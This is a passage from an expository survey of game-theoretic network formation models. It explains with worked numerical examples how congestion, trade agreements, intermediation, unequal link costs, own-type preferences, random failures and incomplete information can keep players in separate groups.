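*A noncooperative model of network formation with decreasing productivity* (Charoensook, 2012) adds congestion to Bala and Goyal's game with two-way flow, where one player can form a link alone. A player with k links passes on a share σₖ of the information that reaches them. With one link, nothing is lost, so σ₁ = 1. Each further link lowers the share by more than the previous one did, until nothing gets through.

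The value of j's information to i is the product of these shares for every player on the path between them, including i and j. Player i's payoff is the total value of this information, including i's own, minus c for each link i pays for.

Suppose that σ₂ = 0.4 and c = 0.6, and that player 1 pays for a link to player 2 while player 3 pays for a link to player 4. Player 1 has information worth 1, gets another 1 from player 2 and pays 0.6, for a payoff of 1.4. If player 1 switched to player 3, player 3 would have two links, and player 1 would get 0.4 each from players 3 and 4, or 0.8 in total, instead of the 1 that player 2 provides. Keeping the old link and adding a new one would be even worse, because player 1 would also become congested.

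In Bala and Goyal's original game, player 1 would switch, because two contacts are worth more than one. Congestion violates the assumption that having other partners does not make a player less valuable. An outsider who copies an insider's link adds to the congestion and so cannot get what the insider has.

The damage can be greater in larger groups. In one of Charoensook's examples, two players pay for links to the same central player, while two others form a pair. Each of the first two gets information from both other members of their group of three. But if a member of the pair also paid for a link to the central player, that player would have three links and pass on no information.

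Charoensook proves that when σ₂ is at most 1/2, no group in a Nash network has more than three members, so no Nash network with more than three players is connected. Congestion this strong is an extreme assumption, since a second link destroys at least half the value of whatever passes through a player, and a third destroys all of it.

Milder congestion has less predictable effects. A centre-sponsored star of five players can be a Nash network at c = 0.5 if the centre still passes on 96.9% of the value with four links. But at c = 0.98, five players have no Nash network if σ₂ is between 0.5 and about 0.707 and a third link destroys all the value, because at least one player would always gain by changing their links.

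Players in this game cannot refuse a link that harms them. Charoensook considers this unrealistic for something like a file-sharing network, where people could turn away a user who slowed down their connection.

Crowding can also make separation desirable. In *A degree-distance-based connections model with negative and positive externalities*, Möhlmeier, Rusinowska and Tanimura (2013) add crowding to the connections model and find that some disconnected networks can then be efficient, though they could not be in the original model.

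### Trade agreements between identical countries

In *Bilateralism and Free Trade*, Goyal and Joshi (2006) treat countries as players and free-trade agreements as links. Each country has one firm, which can sell at home and in any country that has an agreement with its own. Tariffs keep it out of all other markets. Firms in the same market compete by choosing how much to sell.

Let ηᵢ be the number of firms selling in country i, including its own. With suitable units and linear demand, each of these firms earns 1/(ηᵢ + 1)² there. Country i's welfare is its consumers' gain plus its firm's profits in all its markets:

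Sᵢ = ½ · [ηᵢ/(ηᵢ + 1)]² + Σ 1/(ηⱼ + 1)²

where the sum runs over country i and its partners.

If governments maximise this sum, a stable network links every country to every other or leaves out exactly one. Two separate groups cannot be stable, because any country with at least one agreement wants more agreements. The outsider refuses the link here, whereas the insider refuses it in the connections model. With eight countries, an isolated country that signed one agreement would gain 0.097 for its consumers and 0.012 in export profits, but its firm would lose its home monopoly and, with it, 0.139 in profit, so the country's welfare would fall by 0.029. It would gain only if it signed at least three agreements at once.

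Separate groups become possible when governments care mainly about their firms' profits. In the extreme case where they care only about profits, Goyal and Joshi give the example of eight identical countries in two fully linked groups, one of five and one of three. The effects of an agreement between the groups are:

| | New profit abroad | Profit lost at home | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country in the group of five | 0.0400 | 0.0074 | 0.0326 |
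| Country in the group of three | 0.0204 | 0.0225 | −0.0021 |

The country in the group of three refuses the link because it would enter a market that already has five firms and admit a new competitor to a home market that has only three. As in the co-author model, a partner with many links is worth less, and a player with few links loses more by adding one.

A firm entering a newly opened market takes part of its earnings from other foreign firms there, and this encourages further agreements. When a country in the group of five admits another firm, its own firm and the four foreign firms already selling there each lose 0.0074. The government ignores the foreign firms' losses, so it counts only a fifth of the five firms' total loss when deciding whether to open the market.

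The two groups are stable only because, under pairwise stability, a country can cancel just one agreement at a time. A country in the group of three earns 0.1875. Cancelling one agreement would reduce this to 0.174, but cancelling both would give its firm a home monopoly worth 0.25. A country in the group of five earns 0.139 and would also get 0.25 by cancelling all its agreements. If governments could cancel several agreements together, as pairwise Nash stability allows, neither group would be stable.

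Goyal and Joshi consider separate groups consistent with the European Union, the North American Free Trade Agreement and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. But every group in their stable networks is fully linked, and they point out that actual agreements often don't form fully linked groups. Israel, for example, had agreements with both the United States and the European Community, which had none with each other. Identical countries in their model would not keep this pattern.

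The form of competition also matters. If firms competed on price, a single agreement would bring prices down to cost, and a second partner would add nothing, as in the bargaining model. According to Goyal and Joshi, each country would then form at most one agreement, even if its government gave full weight to consumers.

### Intermediaries who want the largest share

Goyal and Vega-Redondo's players benefit from every new trade. In Cabau and Tenev's model, players care only about how important they are as intermediaries compared with others. Let cᵢ be the number of pairs who could no longer reach each other if player i left the network. Player i's payoff is

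uᵢ = cᵢ / Σ cⱼ

where the sum includes i, and the payoff is 0 if nobody is essential to any pair. Links are free. In a line of five, the middle player is essential to four pairs, each of that player's neighbours to three, and the ends to none. The middle player therefore earns 4/10.

If players take the whole network into account, every pairwise stable network is empty or connected. Suppose player i is essential to the connection between players a and b. By linking to each other, a and b would reduce i's importance without affecting their own, so either one with a positive payoff would gain. This leaves at most one player with a positive payoff in each group. If there were two groups, each would therefore include a player with a payoff of 0, and these two players could link and become essential to all connections between the groups.

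The result changes if players consider only the part of the network within a fixed distance. Take two circles of four players, where each player considers only direct partners and the links among them. Every player has two partners who are not linked to each other, and so appears to be their only intermediary. Everyone has the maximum payoff of 1, so nobody can gain from any change. If the players considered the whole network, they would see that their two partners are also connected through the fourth player in the circle. They would all earn 0, and two players from different circles could raise their payoffs to 0.5 each by linking.

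The separate circles are also a bilateral equilibrium. With a full view, only the empty network is.

Cabau and Tenev give another example in which players consider everyone within two steps. Six players form a circle, and six others form a fully linked group. Each circle member sees a line of five players and is in the middle of it, which gives a payoff of 0.4. Linking to the other group would make that player essential to 28 pairs instead of 4, but the new partner would be essential to 25. The player's payoff would fall to 28/71, or 0.394, so the player refuses. If the fully linked group had only five players, the payoff would be exactly 0.4, so the circle member would be indifferent and the link would form.

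Two separate stars are less durable. If the centres do not see beyond their own stars, they have no reason to link, because each already earns 1. But the outer players earn 0, and two from different stars would both gain by linking to each other.

A limited view conflicts with complete information if players would care about distant parts of the network once they knew of them. Cabau and Tenev's definitions also fit players who know the whole network but judge their importance only among people nearby. The groups then stay apart because a new contact can be a rival, which violates the assumption that reaching more players never does harm.

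### When existing links raise or lower the value of a new one

These cases suggest that identical players join a single group if their existing links do not make a link to another group less attractive, but can stay in separate groups if those links reduce the new link's net value below zero for at least one of the two players who would have to form it.

Which groups can coexist depends on whose existing links reduce the value of a new link. In the co-author and trade models, a partner's links reduce that partner's value, but players who already have several links lose less by adding another. Members of two equally large groups therefore want to link, so separate groups must differ in size. In the bargaining and congestion models, a player's own links also reduce the value of a new one, so groups of the same size can stay separate.

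Hellmann states general conditions under which identical players cannot form two linked groups, whatever the exact payoffs. Leaving exact ties aside, two conditions are enough:

1. If a player finds a link to somebody worthwhile, that player also gains from linking to anyone who has at least as many links.
2. If a player finds a link to somebody worthwhile, any other player with at least as many links would also gain from linking to that person.

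Suppose a stable network had two groups. Let j be a player with the most links in the whole network, and let k and l be linked members of the other group. Player j has at least as many links as l. Since k finds the link to l worthwhile, k also wants to link to j, by the first condition. Since l finds the link to k worthwhile, j also wants to link to k, by the second. Both would agree to the link, so the network could not be stable.

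The co-author and trade models violate the first condition, because busy researchers and crowded markets are less attractive partners. In the bargaining model, a second link can be worthless to a player who already has one, which violates the second condition as well.

Hellmann proves that under these conditions, every stable network is a nested split graph. In such a network, for any two players, one is linked to everyone the other is linked to, leaving aside any link between the two. Stars, complete networks, and networks made up of one fully linked group and isolated players all have this form.

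A weaker assumption is that a link worth keeping for a player remains so when that player or others add more links. Under this assumption, either the empty network or the complete network is pairwise Nash stable, but other networks may be stable too.

The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the connections model, a stable network has at most one linked group, but that group can be a circle of five players, which is not a nested split graph. Links within the circle partly substitute for one another, but they do not reduce what a member would gain from reaching a separate group.

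## Unequal costs, unequal values and failing players

Separate groups can also survive when existing links do no harm, if the players differ enough. In the connections model, slight differences are not enough, because the outsider in the replacement argument gains at least δ² more from a link than the insider does. That margin determines how much players can differ before the single-component result can fail.

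### How far link costs can differ

Let cᵢⱼ be what player i pays for a link to player j. Suppose a stable network had two components, with a link ij in one and a link kl in the other. Player i keeps the link to j, so it must bring i a benefit of at least cᵢⱼ. Player k would get at least δ² more than that from a link to j. After paying for it, k would gain at least

cᵢⱼ + δ² − cₖⱼ

By the same reasoning, j would gain at least cₗₖ + δ² − cⱼₖ. If no two link costs differ by δ² or more, both amounts are positive, so a stable network still has at most one component. This bound follows from Jackson and Wolinsky's 1996 proof, though they do not state it.

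With δ = 0.5 the bound is 0.25, and an example with two pairs of players shows that it cannot be looser. Suppose a link within a pair costs 0.49 and a link between the pairs costs 0.76. A link within a pair nets each player 0.5 − 0.49 = 0.01, so nobody cuts it. A link between the pairs would give each of the two players it connects 0.75, which is 0.01 less than it costs, so the pairs stay apart. If that cost falls to 0.73, each of the two players gains 0.02 and the pairs join.

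Larger groups join despite much larger differences in cost, because a link between them reaches more people. Suppose five players live on each of two islands, and links cost 0.20 within an island and 1.40 between islands. The players on each island all link to one another. A first link between the islands brings each of the two players who form it 0.5 + 4 × 0.25 = 1.50, so they form it even though it costs seven times as much as a local link. They gain only 0.10 each after the cost, while the other eight players gain 0.75 each without paying anything. A second link would bring each player forming it at most 0.75, which is less than the 1.40 it costs, so only one link forms between the islands.

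### Whether the payer or the partner makes a link expensive

The bound compares k's and i's costs of linking to the same player, j. If the cost of a link depends only on its recipient, the two costs are equal and cancel. The single-component result then holds however much costs differ between recipients. Some players may stay isolated because linking to them costs too much, but they cannot form a separate group.

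When players pay different costs for links, a stable network can be neither empty nor connected. Let δ = 0.5, and suppose that seven players form a circle and pay 0.76 for each link, while two others form a pair and pay 0.49. Each link in the circle is worth 0.766 to each of the players it joins, so they keep it. A link to a member of the pair would be worth only 0.75 to a circle member, who therefore refuses it, although the pair member would gain 0.885 after paying for the link.

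Differences in how much players value their contacts have the same effect. If every link cost 0.49 but the circle members valued all contacts at 64.5% of the usual amount, they would make the same choices.

### Players who are worth less to others

Now suppose all links cost the same, but player j is worth wⱼδ^d to anyone at distance d, where wⱼ is positive and can differ between players. The proof still works. If outsider k linked to j, k would get at least as much from j and everyone beyond j as insider i gets from its own link to j, plus wᵢδ² from reaching i. A stable network therefore has at most one component, however unequal these values are.

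But low-value players may be left out. Take the three players from the first section, with δ = 0.5 and c = 0.30, and let player 3 be worth only half as much to the others. If players 1 and 2 are linked, a link to player 3 would give either of them 0.25 at a cost of 0.30, so both refuse, even though player 3 would gain 0.45. When all three were worth the same, the line was the only stable shape at this cost. Among identical players, someone can stay isolated beside a linked group only if c is above δ, but here c only has to be above wδ, where w is the value of the player left out.

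When one player can form a link alone, low-value players can link to others without their agreement. In Bala and Goyal's two-way game, an outsider who forms the same link as an insider gets everything the insider gets from it. So if players differ only in how much they are worth to others, a Nash network is still empty or connected.

### Other inequalities when one player can form a link alone

Galeotti's thesis shows that if link costs in the two-way game differ between players but all contacts have the same value, a strict Nash network is still either empty or a single centre-sponsored star. The centre must be a player whose link cost is below the value of one contact, so that player gains by linking to everybody. Players with high costs don't need to pay for any links.

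Several stars can coexist if players value some contacts more than others. Suppose a link costs c = 1.5, four players form two pairs, and one player in each pair pays for the link. Each player values the partner at 2 and each member of the other pair at 0.5. The payers earn 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. A link to the other pair would bring any player 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is less than it costs, so the pairs stay apart.

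If costs can differ for every pair of players, the theory rules out very little. Galeotti proves that any network without redundant links can then be a strict Nash network for some set of costs. The proof gives every existing link a low cost and every missing link a cost too high for it to form.

In Galeotti's one-way model, where only the player who forms a link receives information through it, inequality can leave players outside a group but does not produce two separate wheels. Suppose each player's information is worth 1. Three players with a link cost of 1.5 form a wheel and earn 0.5 each. A fourth player has a link cost of 3.5, which is more than the 3 the player would gain by reaching all of them. Nobody in the wheel links to the fourth player either, because the link would bring 1 and cost 1.5. If the three members had a link cost of 0.8 instead, one of them would link to the outsider.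 All three would then receive the outsider's information, but the outsider would still receive nothing.

Two wheels cannot coexist, just as two groups of identical players cannot, because some player can redirect a link to a group at least as large as their own. The new link costs the same as the old one because the same player pays for it. The circle and the pair above could stay separate only because a player in the connections model cannot replace one partner with another in a single move and needs the new partner's consent.

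Galeotti also lets the cost depend on whom a player links to, as when some websites are easier to use than others. Outsiders can then be as well informed as everyone else. They link to the cheapest member of the group and receive all the group's information, but nobody links to them. In the game with identical players, an insider would redirect a link to such an outsider at no extra cost. With unequal costs, the outsider's information is not worth the switch if linking to the outsider costs over 1 more.

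Even a slight cost difference adds new strict equilibria. One is the three-player network from Galeotti's earlier example, in which player 1 pays for links to players 2 and 3, and each of them pays for a link back. With equal costs, players 2 and 3 are indifferent between linking to player 1 and linking to each other, but they prefer player 1 if that link is slightly cheaper. Galeotti calls this shape a flower, because it consists of several rings that share one player. It is less efficient than the wheel, which connects the same players with three links instead of four.

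### Expensive links between groups

Galeotti's thesis also examines a society of several groups in which links within a group are cheaper than links between groups. Flow is two-way and value does not fall with distance. For two groups of 50 players, with a contact worth 1 and an inside link costing less than 1, the strict Nash networks are:

| Cost of a link between groups | Strict Nash networks |
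|---|---|
| Above the inside cost but below 1 | One connected network |
| Between 1 and 50 | None |
| Above 50 | A separate centre-sponsored star in each group |

So the groups form separate stars only if a link between them costs more than the 50 contacts it would bring.

When outside links cost less than 1, the players form far too many of them. Members of one group pay for a separate link to each of the 50 players in the other, so the network has 49 inside links and 50 outside links. The efficient network has 98 inside links and one outside link. It is not a strict equilibrium, because the player who pays for the outside link could redirect it to someone else in the other group and still reach all 50 players there.

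The same indifference explains the middle row. Nash networks exist there, such as two stars with a link between their centres, but none is strict. A small amount of decay makes the centre of the other star the best person to link to, so linked stars become strict.

If a link costs between 50 and 5,000, the two groups may stay apart even though a link between them would raise the sum of payoffs. The link would bring each of the 100 players 50 new contacts, which are worth 5,000 in total but only 50 to any one player, so no single player would pay for it.

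### People who prefer their own type

In the insider-outsider model, players value contacts in other groups as much as contacts in their own. *Group Segregation in Social Networks* (Aits, Carver and Turrini, 2019) instead keeps link costs equal and has players value contacts of their own type more. Links again require both players' consent, and value falls with distance.

Suppose a contact of one's own type is worth 1 and a contact of the other type is worth v. If vδ is greater than c, anyone gains from a link to any member of the other type, so two separate groups cannot be stable. If v is lower, the outcome depends on group size. Consider two fully linked groups of m players, one of each type. A first link between them would bring each end v[δ + (m − 1)δ²]. With δ = 0.5 and c = 0.20, the groups stay apart only if v is below these values:

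| Players in each group | Groups stay apart if v is below |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.267 |
| 5 | 0.133 |
| 10 | 0.073 |
| 50 | 0.016 |

In large groups, the types therefore stay apart only if people are almost indifferent to the other type or dislike it, so a mild preference for one's own type is not enough.

A negative v represents dislike. Aits and colleagues prove that no stable group mixes the two types if the network has no closed rings. In a mixed group without rings, some link between the types must have players of only one type on its far side. The player on the near side reaches only disliked players through that link, and so cuts it.

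The proof fails if the network contains a ring. In an example from the same paper, six players of alternating types form a circle, so each is linked to two players of the other type and reaches the two others of their own type through them. With δ = 0.8, c = 0.20 and v = −0.01, the circle is pairwise stable. Cutting a link would save a player 0.20 but reduce their benefits by 0.226, mainly because one player of their own type would move from two steps away to four. Adding a direct link to a player of the same type would increase benefits by only 0.159, less than the link's cost of 0.20.

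Each player in the circle earns 0.86. The same six players could also form two separate lines of three, one for each type, which are also stable and give each player at least 1.20. Everyone would therefore be better off in separate groups, whereas in the original connections model a link between two separate groups would benefit everyone in them.

People who dislike each other may also link if there is a third type. Aits and colleagues describe a line of four players in which the middle two dislike each other slightly. Each keeps the link because it leads to someone of a third type whom they like.

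Indirect contacts can also make a group reject one of its members. Suppose each type has ten members, links are free and δ = 0.5. One member of the first type gets along with everybody and has links to all ten members of the second type. The other nine dislike the second type, with v = −0.25. A link to their tolerant member would give each of them 0.5 from that member but a total of −0.625 from the ten people reached through that member. The nine therefore form their own group without the tolerant member. This example violates the premise that reaching more people never does harm.

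Aits and colleagues also simulated 15 players of three types, with random levels of tolerance and δ = 0.9. As the link cost rose, contact between types fell. Once the cost passed 0.4 or 0.5, contact within types rose again as players replaced links to other types with links to their own. Above 0.7, the simulations always ended in the empty network, which they describe as the only stable one. The simulations are weak evidence for this, because every one started without links and a contact of one's own type was worth at most 0.72. Above that cost, nobody would form the first link even if a larger stable network existed.

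### Firms that refuse less productive partners

Unequal players can also split into groups by ability, even if they have no preference for their own type. *The R&D Productivity Puzzle* (Heydari, Kanik and Montoya-Blandón, 2026) studies firms that share research but sell competing products. Links cost nothing, and each firm's research reduces its partners' production costs as much as its own. The firms choose their links, then their research effort, then their output. An effort of e costs a firm φe² and reduces production costs by e if the firm is one of the most productive, but by only θe if it is less productive, where θ is between 0 and 1.

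Suppose two firms differ in productivity but have the same other partners. If they are also linked to each other, they share all their research, so their production costs and sales are equal. But the more productive firm puts in more effort and pays more for it, so it earns less. With four firms, φ = 4 and θ = 0.5, the model's formulas imply that the more productive firm earns 0.8% less than the less productive one if all four firms are linked to each other. If the two cut only the link between them, the more productive firm earns 14% more than the other.

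These percentages compare the two firms but do not show whether the productive firm's own profit rises when it cuts the link. To find out, Heydari and colleagues calculate every stable network for two productive and two less productive firms. If the gap in productivity is small, the complete network is stable, as it is for identical firms. If the gap is large, the only stable network consists of two separate pairs, one of productive firms and one of less productive firms. For some gaps in between, both networks are stable.

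The less productive firms would like to join the productive ones, but the productive firms refuse because they would gain little useful research and would strengthen a competitor. The groups can be the same size, whereas in Goyal and Joshi's model of trade agreements, separate groups of identical countries had to differ in size.

The split can benefit society as a whole. In simulations with six firms, total welfare (profits plus consumers' gains) was highest when the two types stayed apart and lowest in the complete network. Total welfare can therefore fall if the less productive firms improve enough for the complete network to replace the separate groups. Firms with many partners put less effort into research, partly because each partner is also a competitor that benefits from that research.

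### Payoffs with no common structure

Herings and colleagues draw every player's payoff for every network independently at random, which is the opposite extreme from the connections model. An insider's payoff from a link then can't be used to predict what an outsider would get from it, so the replacement argument doesn't apply.

Among four players, their formula gives a probability of 833/20,736, or about 4.0%, that a particular network of two separate linked pairs is stable. For a line of three with one isolated player, which also has two links, the probability is about 4.7%. So splitting the links between two groups makes little difference to the chance of stability.

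Joining the groups adds links, which makes the network less likely to be stable. A line of four players is therefore less likely to be stable than two separate pairs. In the connections model, by contrast, the two pairs are never stable, while the line is stable at some link costs.

Whether one network is stable also has almost no bearing on whether another is. Two networks that differ by a single link are never both stable, except in an exact tie. If they differ by three or more links, knowing whether one is stable gives no information about whether the other is. In the connections model, a stable network remains stable however its players are relabelled.

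### Players who fail at random

Players who are identical when they form links can also differ later because some fail. In the model by Lombardi and colleagues, each player survives independently with probability p. Players choose and pay for links before they know who will survive. A failed player disappears with all of their links, so the survivors may lose contact or need longer paths to reach each other. Survivors then receive the usual benefits of the connections model.

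A direct link is useful only if both ends survive, so its expected direct benefit is p²δ. A contact two steps away through a single intermediary has an expected value of p³δ², because three players must survive. With q = 1 − p as the probability of failure, the main networks are stable at the following link costs. The last two columns are for six players with δ = 0.5:

| Network | Stable if | Range at p = 1 | Range at p = 0.1 |
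|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | c ≤ p²(δ − δ² + qⁿ⁻²δ²) | Up to 0.25 | Up to 0.00414 |
| Star | p²(δ − pδ²) ≤ c ≤ p²δ | 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.00475 to 0.005 |
| Empty | c ≥ p²δ | From 0.50 | From 0.005 |

Lombardi and colleagues give an example in which the star is stable for link costs from 19/4000 to 1/200. Without failures, the star is stable over the upper half of the costs below the value of a direct link, but with a survival probability of 10%, it is stable over only the top twentieth. The outer players depend on the centre to reach one another, and the centre usually fails, so they prefer direct links unless those links cost almost as much as they are worth.

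Between the complete network and the star, other networks become stable. One consists of two sets of three players, with each player linked to everyone in the other set and nobody in their own. By Lombardi and colleagues' general conditions, this network is stable for link costs between about 0.00432 and 0.00536. Above 0.005, a link costs more than its direct benefit, but players keep it because it also provides a spare route to members of their own set if other partners fail. The empty network is stable at these costs too, so the players again face a coordination failure. Lombardi and colleagues prove that at least one stable network exists at every link cost.

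Spare routes also change which networks are efficient. Without failures, a circle of four players is never efficient unless it exactly ties with another network. With δ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the circle is the only efficient network when c is between about 0.205 and 0.259. It has one more link than the star, but opposite players can still reach each other if one of the two players between them fails.

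Lombardi and colleagues do not discuss separate groups, but the replacement argument still works with their payoffs. Suppose again that a stable network has links ij and kl in different components.

1. Player k would get p²δ from j, since both must survive. The link to j gives player i at most that much from j.
2. For any player x beyond j, the same players must survive for k to reach x through j as for i to do so, except that k must survive instead of i. The two have the same survival probability, so k would get at least as much from x as the link to j brings i.
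3. Player k would also reach i if all three of k, j and i survive, which adds p³δ².

The link costs k and i the same amount, so k gains at least p³δ² more from it than i does. The same comparison applies to j and l. Both j and k therefore want the link, so a stable network has at most one component at any positive survival probability.

However, the margin shrinks faster than the value of a link. At p = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the margin is 0.00025, or 5% of a link's expected direct benefit, compared with 50% when nobody fails. Much smaller differences in cost could therefore keep two groups apart. Suppose a link within a pair costs each player 0.0049 and a link between pairs costs each player 0.0053. The link within a pair gives each player a net gain of 0.0001. The link between pairs would bring each of the two players it connects 0.00525, which is less than it costs, so the pairs do not join.

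This fragility depends on players failing independently. If a single shock made all players survive or fail together, a player two steps away would be as likely to be available as a direct partner. Every benefit would then be p times its usual value. At p = 0.1, the margin would be 0.025, which is a hundred times as large as under independent failure and again half the value of a direct link.

Lombardi and colleagues leave unequal survival probabilities for later work. The replacement argument might not hold in that case, because an outsider who is more likely to fail than the insider would benefit less often from the same link.

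## When players do not know values or cannot see the network

The replacement argument shows that an outsider would gain more from a link than the insider who already has it. But outsiders will act on this only if they know it. A player may not know how valuable a stranger is as a contact, or may not see who is linked to whom. Either can keep identical players in separate groups, although players who see the links can often work out the values.

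### Learning what a partner is worth

Suppose a direct partner is worth either 6 or 4, a link costs each of its two players 5, and the value falls by 40% with each further step. A player worth 4 brings 4 at distance one, 2.4 at distance two and 1.44 at distance three. Everyone sees the links, but nobody knows what a stranger is worth. All players believe that 60% of strangers are worth 6 and the rest 4, so they expect a stranger to be worth 5.2 as a direct partner.

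The players start with no links. In each period, two of them meet at random. If they are not linked, they form a link when neither expects to lose by it. If they are linked, either can cut the link. Players learn the value of everyone they become connected to, directly or through others, and judge each change by its immediate effect.

If everyone knew the values from the start, players worth 4 would never get a link, because a link to an isolated one brings 4 and costs 5. Players worth 6 would all join one group, because even an isolated one is worth 1 more than the link costs. A network of identical players would therefore be empty if they were all worth 4 and connected if they were all worth 6.

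Suppose that six players are all worth 4 but don't know it. Players 1 and 2 meet, each expects 5.2, and they link. Players 2 and 3 meet next, then 3 and 4, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6. Each time, two strangers link and each finds out that the other is worth only 4. Finally, players 1 and 6 meet. They are at opposite ends of a line and already know each other's value, but a link would also bring each closer to the others. It is worth 5.02 to each in total, so they form it.

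The six players are now in a circle. Each gets 4 from each of two partners, 2.4 from each of the two players at distance two and 1.44 from the player opposite, and pays 10 for two links, which leaves 4.24. Cutting a link would save 5 but lose 5.02, and adding a link to the player opposite would bring only 2.56, less than its cost of 5. No player wants to cut or add a link, even though everybody now knows that a link to an isolated player loses 1.

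This circle would also be stable if everyone had known the values from the start, but the players could not have reached it one link at a time. The same coordination failure occurs in the basic model when link costs exceed δ. Here, mistaken optimism leads the players to form links even at the stages where a link costs more than it is worth.

Forming a circle also takes luck. If players 1 and 2 meet again before the circle closes, player 2 cuts their link because player 1 brings only 4. Of the roughly 11.4 million possible sequences of six first meetings, 43,200 can produce a circle, or about 1 in 264. The players can also get there by longer routes.

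A seventh player worth 4 can end up outside the circle. A member of the circle who meets this player expects a value of 5.2 and forms a link, then learns the true value and cuts the link if they are the next pair to meet. By then all six members know the seventh player's value, and they refuse any further link with that player. So identical players who start without knowing each other's value can form a circle that leaves one player out. They could not reach this network from the empty network if they knew the values.

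Two separate linked groups still cannot last in this example. A link to someone who already has a partner is worth at least 4 + 2.4 = 6.4 to a newcomer, even if that person and their partner both have the lower value. This is more than the link costs.

### Who ends up in the centre

The order of meetings can also put the least valuable player in the centre. Suppose player 1 is worth 4 and players 2, 3 and 4 are each worth 6. Player 1 would be left out if the players knew these values, but if they don't, player 1 might meet each of the others before any other pair meets, and link to all three.

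Player 2 is disappointed at first. But once player 3 has joined, player 2's link to player 1 brings 4 from player 1 and 3.6 from player 3, so it is worth keeping. In the finished star, each outer player earns 6.2 and player 1 earns 3. Two outer players would gain only 2.4 each from a direct link, so they don't form one.

In 2015, Song and van der Schaar studied players who differ in value but share the same beliefs about strangers. Zhang and Carver restate a theorem from that work in *The Impact of Incomplete Information on Network Formation with Heterogeneous Agents*. If nobody expects to lose by linking to a stranger, every network that can form under complete information can also form under incomplete information. The same holds for networks that form and then remain stable.

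We can take a series of meetings that produces some network under complete information and leave out every meeting at which nothing changed.

1. If two players formed a link knowing each other's value, they would also form it as strangers, because they expect to gain from any stranger.
2. If a player cut a link, the two players already knew each other, so the decision is the same.
3. Once the network has formed, strangers may still try links that known values would not support. They learn from these links and can cut them when they meet again.

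The circle of low-value players and the star around player 1 show that the reverse does not hold. Both can form and last under incomplete information, but neither can form from the empty network when players know the values.

The theorem depends on the optimistic expectations. If the players believed that only 40% of strangers were worth 6, they would expect 4.8 from a stranger and never form a first link, even when both players were worth 6 and each would gain 1 by linking. Sun and Parilina (2024), in *Dynamic Network Formation with Ordered Partitioning and Incomplete Information*, find the same thing when players are unsure about costs. In their model, the cost of a link depends on how far apart the two players' groups are, and players discover each other's group only by connecting. If everyone expects a link to cost more than it is worth, the empty network is the only outcome. These players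 do not accept an expected loss to learn about others, though players who looked further ahead might.

Players keep the disappointing links because of their indirect benefits. Without those benefits, each link in the circle of six would be worth 4 and cost 5, and the players would cut it as soon as they met again. The model in *Reputational Learning and Network Dynamics* has no indirect benefits, and its links keep changing as new information arrives.

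### Groups that misjudge each other

In the example above, everyone has the same beliefs about strangers. Zhang and Carver let beliefs differ between players and be wrong. Each player belongs to a social group that everyone can see and also has a hidden type. Benefits are those of the connections model. A link costs c_L if the two players have the same hidden type and a higher amount, c_H, if they do not. The players do not care about visible groups at all, but they use them to guess a stranger's type. If player i thinks that a stranger has i's own type with probability π, the expected cost of a link is

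π · c_L + (1 − π) · c_H

Once two players link, they learn each other's type and remember it.

An isolated stranger offers a benefit of δ, so two isolated players link if both believe that π is at least (c_H − δ)/(c_H − c_L). A member of a larger group also offers access to the rest of that group. If the group has m members, its best-connected member offers at most δ + (m − 1)δ², so a player refuses even that member if

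π < [c_H − δ − (m − 1)δ²] / (c_H − c_L)

With δ = 0.5, c_L = 0.20 and c_H = 2.00, the thresholds are:

| Players in the other group | Most that a link can bring | Refuse if π is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 83% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 69% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 56% |
| 5 | 1.50 | 28% |
| 7 | 2.00 | Never refuse |

Suppose ten players all have the same hidden type but belong to two visible groups of five, and everyone is linked to everyone else in their own group. A link between the groups would actually cost 0.20 and bring 1.50, a gain of 1.30 for each of the two players who formed it. The other eight would gain 0.75 each, so the sum of payoffs would rise by 8.60. But if the members of one group think there is only a 20% chance that someone in the other group shares their type, they expect the link to cost 1.64 and refuse it. Since no link forms, they never find out that they are wrong.

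These ten players have identical payoffs, every link would cost them the same, and no link does any harm. The single-component result fails only because some of them have wrong beliefs. One player's pessimism is enough to prevent a link, because either player can refuse it.

The larger the other group, the more pessimistic a player must be to turn it down, just as larger groups in the previous section joined despite larger differences in cost. A player would have to be almost certain of a mismatch to refuse a group of six, and no belief could justify refusing a group of seven.

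Zhang and Carver also ran simulations and concluded that even mildly biased beliefs are an important driver of segregation. The simulations start from the empty network, where pessimism has the largest effect because an isolated stranger has no other contacts to make up for the risk. Groups that already had some links between them might be harder to separate.

The players in the two groups of five do not prefer their own kind, and accurate information would bring the groups together. An observer might still infer such a preference, which people do have in Aits and colleagues' model. Ignorance can also reduce separation, since players who cannot tell who shares their type may link to other types by accident. Van der Schaar and Zhang (2015) study how incomplete information and learning may reduce stratification in this way.

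### Seeing only part of the network

Players may know what a contact is worth but not whom they already reach. *Imperfect Monitoring in Communication Networks* (McBride, 2004) adds this limitation to Bala and Goyal's game with two-way flow, in which one player can form and pay for a link alone. Each player sees only the links within x steps, so players see their own links when x = 1 and also their partners' links when x = 2.

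Nash equilibrium assumes that players respond to what the others actually do, which is too much to ask if they cannot see it. McBride uses conjectural equilibrium instead. A network is a conjectural equilibrium if each player has beliefs about the network such that:

1. the player's own links are a best response to those beliefs; and
2. the beliefs do not contradict anything the player sees, including his or her own payoff.

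Players' beliefs may be wrong as long as nothing they observe contradicts them. Every Nash network is still an equilibrium, because observations never contradict correct beliefs, but other networks can now be equilibria too.

Suppose a contact is worth 1 and a link costs its payer 0.9. If players see the whole network, every Nash network is minimally connected. If they see only their own links (x = 1), a circle of three can also last. Each player sees their own two links but not the link between the other two, so they think the network is a line with no redundant link. In general, members of a circle see x links in each direction, so they cannot tell it is a circle if it has more than 2x members.

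Separate groups can also last. Take eight players in two lines of four, 1–2–3–4 and 5–6–7–8, with x = 1. Player 2 sees its links to players 1 and 3 and can infer from its payoff that its group has four members, so one of the five remaining players must belong to it. Suppose player 2 thinks that each of the five is equally likely to be that member and that the other four are isolated. A link to any one of them then has a 4/5 chance of bringing in a new contact. Its expected value of 0.8 is less than its cost of 0.9, so player 2 does not form it.

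Player 1, at the end of the line, sees only player 2 and knows that two of the other six players belong to the group. Player 1 therefore expects a new link to be worth 0.67 on average and does not form one either, and the same goes for everybody else. But a link to anyone in the other line would actually bring four new contacts and a net gain of 3.1.

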